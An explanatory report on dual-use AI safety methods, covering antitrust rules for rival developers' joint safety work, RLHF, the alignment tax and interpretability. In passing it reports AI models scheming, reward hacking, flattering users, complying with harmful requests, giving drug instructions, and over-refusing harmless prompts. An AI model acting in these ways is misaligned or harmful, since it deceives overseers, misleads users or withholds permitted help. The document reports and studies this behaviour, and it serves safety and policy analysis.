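# Dual-use safety techniques and the line between safety and capabilities collaboration among rival AI developers

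## Joint AI safety work and the antitrust rules that apply to it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, do a good deal of it, and since 2023 several of them have done some of it jointly, although they compete for the same customers and engineers. Antitrust law leaves competitors plenty of room for joint research but much less for agreements about how fast, or in what direction, they will develop their products. Joint safety research is hard to separate from product development in AI because many methods that make a model safer also raise its capabilities, meaning which useful tasks it can do and how well.

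Suppose two frontier developers work together to improve a safety training method in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and the model is trained toward the kind they prefer. Both companies want models that refuse to help a poisoner and don't deceive users, so they pool engineers and share results. A year later the models refuse more of the requests they should refuse, but they also follow instructions more closely and write better code, and both companies' customers notice. The two rivals have jointly improved their competing products, even though everyone involved thinks of the project as safety work, and each now knows a fair amount about how the other trains its models. A method that serves safety and also raises capabilities or commercial value is a dual-use technique, and the gain in capabilities is its capability spillover.

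The companies might expect the spillover and agree to keep the method out of their products until they understand it better. That would avoid joint product development, but it would be an agreement to limit what they sell, which antitrust law treats more strictly than joint development.

### What antitrust law protects

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, protects rivalry among sellers, on the theory that buyers get lower prices and better goods when each seller has to win their business independently. Companies compete on innovation as well as price, and each spends on research partly because it fears a competitor will get there first. An agreement that removes this fear can hurt buyers even if prices stay the same, because new products may arrive later or not at all. This matters a great deal in frontier AI, where developers win customers largely by releasing better models.

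The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to delay a model does not breach it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) police such agreements, and those injured by one can sue for three times their losses.

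Courts usually apply one of two standards. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without examining their effects, so a defendant cannot justify price fixing by arguing that the price was fair. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show harm in some market. The defendant may then offer a justification, such as that the venture produced something neither company could have made alone, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same result.

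It is unclear how much a reduced risk to the public counts when weighed against harm to competition. One antitrust specialist who contributed to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought that agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh the two. The specialist also thought that the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules out such weighing.

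The corresponding European Union rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Such an agreement is still exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions needed to achieve this and leaves substantial competition in place.

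### Developing together and holding back together

Safety work can turn into coordination on capabilities in two ways. Rivals may develop capabilities jointly, and so stop competing to develop them, or they may agree to limit or delay them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists the main forms that cooperation between developers could take:

- testing one another's models
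- reporting safety incidents to one another
- exchanging alignment methods (techniques for making a model act as its developer intends)
- pooling computing power
- setting technical standards
- agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold

Exchanging methods and pooling computers mostly lead to joint development, while a pause is a deliberate restraint. A standard is also a restraint if it bars members from releasing a model before it passes a test, but not if it only sets a common format for test results.

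Joint development can weaken competition because two teams that would have tried different approaches try only one, and neither company gains a lead that the other must answer. The harm depends on how many capable competitors remain outside the project. There may also be a benefit, since companies with complementary skills can sometimes build what none of them would have built alone. Because the harms and benefits vary, courts generally examine joint research under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act confirms this treatment for qualifying ventures and allows plaintiffs' damages to be limited to their actual losses.

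That Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. An agreement to hold back a product deprives buyers of it immediately, while the claimed benefit, fewer accidents or attacks, goes largely to people who are not buying anything. A court used to asking whether customers got more or better goods would find little benefit to weigh against that harm. Felstead illustrates the difficulty with a coordinated pause, in which developers would notify their competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, all stop work on models of that type, and resume once adequate protections were in place. He thinks this might be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily construe it as a restriction of output, one of the classic things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

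OpenAI's charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Keeping that promise would end OpenAI's own development effort and put its engineers to work on a rival's. Felstead points out that a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone, and so fall outside Section 1. Assistance is different, because the other project would presumably have to accept it, which would create an agreement. Felstead doubts that this will happen soon, if ever, because the charter gives no measurable test for when a project qualifies.

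Lawyers identified the tension between antitrust law and cooperation among AI companies before there was much joint work. In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for such cooperation, chiefly under EU law, and argued that careful design could ease that tension. Felstead, writing about American law, also expects most safety collaborations to survive scrutiny, but worries that a developer under commercial pressure may drop a lawful project because the investigation alone would cost too much. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since projects that nobody starts leave few traces.

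### The joint work that exists

The longest-running collaboration is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 (The Star, *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It runs working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on the security of AI systems and on the safety policies that developers adopt for their strongest models. It also publishes technical reports and makes research grants through an AI Safety Fund.

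The Frontier Model Forum's most delicate activity from an antitrust point of view is the exchange of information. All its member companies signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum spent a year working out the scope with their technical experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. Members may share vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and threats, such as groups trying to gain unauthorized access to a model. They may also share "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act autonomously.

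A rival learns little about a company's business plans from a jailbreak report. It may learn more from a report on capabilities of concern, because a company that discloses that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also reveals roughly how far along that model is. Antitrust lawyers call this competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as release dates and training plans, that let rivals predict or match each other's conduct. The Forum's original announcement used an even broader phrase, "capability advances". An antitrust lawyer would prefer the narrower "capabilities of concern", but the difficulty remains because skill at hacking overlaps with skill at programming.

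In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went a step further and tested each other's models. Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on four subjects:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models did well at obeying the operator's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test the operator gave the model a password to protect and an attacker tried to coax it out. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 had perfect scores.
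- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models resisted less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.
- **Hallucination**, the invention of false facts. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which spared users some errors but made the models less useful. o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more.
- **Scheming**, or covertly working against the people a model is supposed to serve. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned at length before acting than when it did not.

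OpenAI warned against treating these results as a ranking. In one of the instruction tests, for example, people had developed the attacking prompts against OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing and oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to cooperate with misuse, and even gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

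The exercise was mostly safety work, but it also gave each company a detailed assessment of its product by its closest competitor. Some of the results, such as how often a model refuses to answer, matter to paying customers as much as to safety researchers. OpenAI took Anthropic's findings as further evidence for the value of reasoning models "both in overall capabilities and in alignment and safety". It also reported that GPT-5, launched that August, had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. It did not attribute those gains to Anthropic's tests, and the timing makes a connection unlikely.

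The antitrust risk was low because the models were already on sale and both companies published their findings, so neither learned much about the other's private plans. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why they tested only released models. Testing before release would be more useful for safety, since developers could fix problems before launch, but it would also reveal an unreleased product to a competitor.

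By September 2026 the companies' cooperation had moved closer to the question of who may release what. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as an example of companies that help one another on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Some in Washington disagreed about the waiver, and a bill then before Congress would give AI companies a narrow exemption for sharing certain safety information.

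Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, largely at the industry's expense. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

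A testing body of this kind could be good for safety and still raise antitrust concerns. If members may not release a model until it passes, the leading sellers have agreed on a condition for bringing products to market and written the test that smaller companies may have to meet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but his complaint was about who writes the rules and who gets to take part, which a court would probably consider too. By 21 September the companies also faced an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal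 agreement* (2026).

### American guidance in December 2026

Developers are making these plans without current official guidance. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which explained how they would analyse joint ventures and included "safety zones" for collaborations they would not ordinarily challenge. The zone for research covered projects that left at least three other independent efforts able and willing to do closely similar work. A joint project of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would therefore have qualified only if there were at least three other developers of comparable ability. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer reflected current law.

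Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal when he was a commissioner. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidance and took comments until 24 April. They asked about subjects including information sharing, joint licensing and algorithmic pricing, but their announcement did not mention AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and appear not to have released a draft by early December. Although Ferguson wants clearer rules, in September he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

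The withdrawal removed the agencies' published account of how they would use their discretion, which private plaintiffs were already free to ignore. It changed no statute and overturned no court decision. A developer can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular project, in which the department states whether it would currently challenge the proposed collaboration. Felstead considers this more onerous than relying on general guidelines. Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, and many of them wanted guidance. One, who thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, asked for prompt replies to requests for business review letters and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

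## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety method and product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a model of human preferences. Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals introduced its modern form in 2017, and five years later it helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Two companies that wanted to cooperate on the safety use and compete on the commercial one would find few points in the procedure where the two separate.

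### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result can continue a document fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Developers usually correct some of this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. RLHF then adds three steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a human judge picks the better one. The records of these choices are preference data.
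2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, learns to give higher scores to the answers that judges preferred.
3. **Train the main model against the reward model.** The main model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

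The second step relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in this form:

P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

P(A > B) is the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for those answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap in points predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

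For the third step, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the fine-tuned model it started from. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The penalty stops the model from settling on one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the scores become unreliable further away. Bai and colleagues found this when they trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and then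 trained a model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, that reward model scored the answers higher than the other did.

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If training has already raised the probability of A from 1% to 8% and left B at 1%, the penalty on A is β times the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08β. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.21 and A's reward is 1.79, still well above B's 1.0, so training continues to favor A. With β at 1, A's reward falls to −0.08 and training moves the model back toward its starting point.

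### Where safety enters

Neither formula includes a term for harm. The same training code makes the model more useful when A is a clear explanation of a tax form and B is a muddled one, and safer when A is a refusal to help a poisoner and B is the recipe for the poison.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained for helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. Their crowd workers used two slightly different versions of one chat interface. In the first, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse of the pair. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons, and a single reward model could learn from the mixture. The two kinds of data differed only in what the workers typed and what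 the researchers told them to look for.

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, it told its human judges to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these as what the researchers really cared about, but leaves for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse. As a result, InstructGPT followed most instructions, including harmful ones, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for it.

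Harmlessness is also hard to work on alone. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Some of their early models recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure, because bland, evasive answers easily score well on harmlessness. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A joint project that excluded helpfulness to stay within "safety" would probably produce models that refuse too much.

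### From Atari games to ChatGPT

The 2017 work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, which now compete. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for goals that nobody can write down precisely, such as scrambling an egg, and they linked this difficulty to worries about systems whose objectives differ from human values. Their experiments, which had no obvious use in a product, trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips of the software's behavior, each one or two seconds long. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the software's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

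By 2020 the commercial value was easier to see. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The method had substituted for a good deal of model size, although longer summaries explained part of the advantage. The team still gave a safety reason for the work, which was that the mistakes of more powerful systems would be harder to spot and more dangerous.

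InstructGPT was a stronger example in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest InstructGPT added 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although the tuning data contained little of either. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on conversations with much the same method.

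OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, now rivals, got much of their expertise in RLHF from one safety group at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that his team there polished its summarisation work until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to products, and their effort became a separate team. Dario Amodei, the manager who had persuaded Christiano to use real human feedback in the first project, later co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had started the language-model work, left for DeepMind. By 2024 a developer could also get RLHF software from a general toolkit, *NeMo-Aligner* (2024).

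### What came after

AI feedback began as safety work. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model replaces the human judge of harmlessness by comparing answers against written principles. These comparisons cost little, which makes them attractive for improving any quality a developer chooses. Anthropic still uses a written constitution. It describes the goal of Claude Opus 4.7's post-training, meaning all the training after the initial text prediction, as making an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution's values, and it lists no separate safety product at the end of that process.

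Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, had no particular safety purpose. It trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) traces the loss to the Bradley-Terry formula. In effect, the loss replaces the score r in that formula with β log[π/π₀], which also appears in the KL penalty. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, adopted the method because it is simpler to run.

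Developers can train a model by rewarding each correct reasoning step instead of only the final answer. OpenAI researchers argued in 2023 that this both improved mathematical performance and was safer, because it rewarded reasoning that people had checked. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) listed such rewards simply as one way to bring out a model's ability to reason.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers came from capabilities research. It keeps the third step of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. The stage of R1's training that looks most like safety training was also partly capability training. In that later stage, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness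 "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities", according to its technical report, as quoted by Huang and colleagues.

Developers still use human preferences to train the largest models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the data used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that it made alignment improvements to GPT-6 Astra at every stage, from choosing pretraining data to grading answers during reinforcement learning. Developers do not publish how much each method contributes, but alignment is plainly not a separate module that a company could share with a rival.

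### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a model loses through safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Ouyang and colleagues found it in InstructGPT, which at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. They removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. They said the tax mattered because developers may not adopt a safety method that makes their models worse, and a high tax would reward developers who skip the method. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to look for dual-use methods, which preserve or even improve capability.

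Bai and colleagues found that RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the scores of small models on a range of language tests. It raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters when the test gave no worked examples, and left them about the same when it did. One reason for the difference may be that nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which were unlike what small models write. This safety training also made large models that had already been trained on Python modestly better at programming, although the crowd workers had contributed almost no code. Giving the original model a better prompt helped slightly more.

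Later results are less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The loss can be especially large for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They measured its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of harmful questions to which it gave harmful answers.

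| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training on long chains of thought | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much less safe. Training on the brief refusals then restored its safety but left it worse at reasoning than before the reasoning training.

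This tax seems to come largely from doing safety training as a separate final stage. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on safety, mathematics and code in the same run. For harmful prompts, an AI grader scores whether the model recognises the danger, whether its reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. For mathematics and code, a program checks the result. Each training step produces two directions for adjusting the model, one for safety and one for reasoning. When they conflict, the method removes the part of the safety direction that points against reasoning and applies what remains.

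With this method, the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model improved on both. However, safety training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless prompts. On a set of harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. The researchers reduced this to 22.3% by adding harmless prompts to the training, but a customer would still notice the increase.

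Reducing the capability lost to safety training complicates cooperation between rivals, because the method that sacrifices the least capability also depends most on how a company trains its product. Sun and colleagues used public collections of mathematics and coding problems to protect their models' reasoning. A frontier developer would want to protect abilities that came from its own private training, and would probably need its own data and graders to do so.

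### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano wrote his essay to answer the charge that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He thought RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, since imitation learning worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. He also thought somebody else would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He expected safety research in general to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to advance capabilities. In a footnote he guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

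He also argued that even a successful effort to hold RLHF back would have been a mistake. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised. Meanwhile, researchers would have had no working version of the basic method to study for failures.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of investment in capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano answered that OpenAI's last model before RLHF was only modestly worse than its successor. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and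 that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made a broader criticism in 2023. He argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI development by making AI attractive to customers and investors and acceptable to governments. He thought few people would have paid much attention to ChatGPT if it had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. Nielsen saw a dilemma, because work that might make AI safe also brings closer the systems that the researchers doing it fear, but he did not conclude that they should stop.

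Most of the evidence on RLHF's commercial importance is against Christiano, and some of it comes from papers he co-wrote. InstructGPT's judges preferred the RLHF model to one of the same size trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well". But a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were or how much more a customer would pay for them.

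His claim that others would have developed RLHF is better supported. Academics had trained software on human preferences for years before 2017, and Google built its LaMDA chatbot from human ratings without reinforcement learning. Habryka objected that no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. That overlooks DeepMind, which in March 2022 published a question-answering system trained with RLHF. But Irving co-wrote the paper, so this work also came partly from the original safety group. RLHF would probably have arrived without them, perhaps a year or two later. The figures of "a few days" and $10 billion are not measurements, and no one can confidently say how valuable that delay would have been.

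Nielsen's argument holds even if Christiano is right about RLHF. Supervised training on good dialogues is also practical alignment work, so being able to use it instead shows only that RLHF was replaceable. Companies sell alignment as a feature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". But safety work can also slow development. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* report, OpenAI paused some of the model's training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer.

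Christiano wanted researchers to justify each RLHF project by showing that it addresses an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that its human judges cannot detect. He rejected the idea that any progress on RLHF counts as progress on alignment. Much of the RLHF that developers now do would probably fail his test, although it uses the same code as work that would pass.

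## Interpretability as an input to better models

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal states represent and compute. Safety researchers want it because a model's answers may not show why it gave them, or whether it would behave differently when unobserved. Engineers who want a better product also need to know why a model fails. Until recently interpretability did little for either group, but researchers have now begun to use it in training models.

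### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are different ways of interpreting these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that recognises one concept. The researcher collects text with and without the concept, records the activations h, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

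p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) to detect an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task. A probe gives a safety researcher a cheap alarm for a known danger, even when the model's answer looks innocent. But it finds only what somebody thought to look for, and it shows only that the activations contain information about the concept. To learn whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

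A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without a list drawn up in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands, and then rebuilds the original from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. In the standard form, training minimises this loss:

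L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activity, weighted by λ. With λ at 0.1, an error of 0.5 and activity of 10 give a loss of 1.5, while an error of 0.9 and activity of 3 give 1.2, so training moves towards the sparser, less accurate version. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, for example, describes features for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Safety researchers can therefore use an SAE to find concepts that nobody had thought to test for, although it often splits one concept into several narrow features.

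Researchers usually use SAEs because individual neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes this and argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are readable as they stand, even in models with trillions of parameters.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, links features into an explanation of a single answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a sparse, more readable substitute, run a prompt through it, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They discard the weak links and test the remaining graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. In one example, a model naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, it answered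 "Sacramento". Safety researchers can use such a graph to check whether a model's written reasoning is the reasoning it used. Each graph covers only one prompt, and the substitute is an imperfect copy.

### New architectures: induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The best-known case of capability spillover from interpretability began with induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Okafor" more likely. The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this claim on an artificial prediction task. Disabling the induction heads reduced models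 of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to improve state space models. These models carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other, as the attention layers of a Transformer do. They therefore handle long texts with less computation, but they were worse than Transformers at modeling language. The paper tested them on two artificial tasks that the earlier work had linked to learning from prompts: recalling the token that followed a marker, and recalling which value went with which key. Existing state space models did poorly, so the researchers designed a layer, H3, to do both. The table gives accuracy on the two tasks, and perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

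| Model | Recall after a marker | Recall by key | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer, at 19.6, but a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers did nearly as well, at 19.8, so the H3 layer contributed very little to the improvement over the Transformer.

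In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 and chose among designs using a wider set of tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. The induction-head work influenced H3 directly and Hyena less directly, providing a diagnosis and a set of tests for both projects. The mathematics came largely from signal processing and earlier work on more efficient attention.

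Neither design displaced the Transformer. One researcher who replied to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, knew of no capability advance from interpretability that had persisted as models grew. That claim was fair at the time but is now slightly too strong. Mamba, a later architecture co-designed by Tri Dao of the H3 team, adapted the H3 block, and companies such as Nvidia and AI21 have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) adds other cases, including better vision models and the improved encodings of word position that helped make very long prompts possible. However, Potts counts any careful analysis of a network's behaviour as interpretability, and under that definition nearly any advance would owe something to it.

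### Diagnosing faults and choosing data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used SAEs to predict what a model would learn from preference data before training on it. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. For each pair, they measured which features were more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, expecting training to strengthen those features. They then trained the model and compared the results with their predictions. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much features changed (an R² of 0.9). For behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%.

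Some of the preference data was plainly harmful. Many preferred answers complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and preference training did make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Other examples taught the model to flatter people who had nonsensical theories of physics, or to offer links to support services that almost never existed. The oddest group of examples rewarded stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

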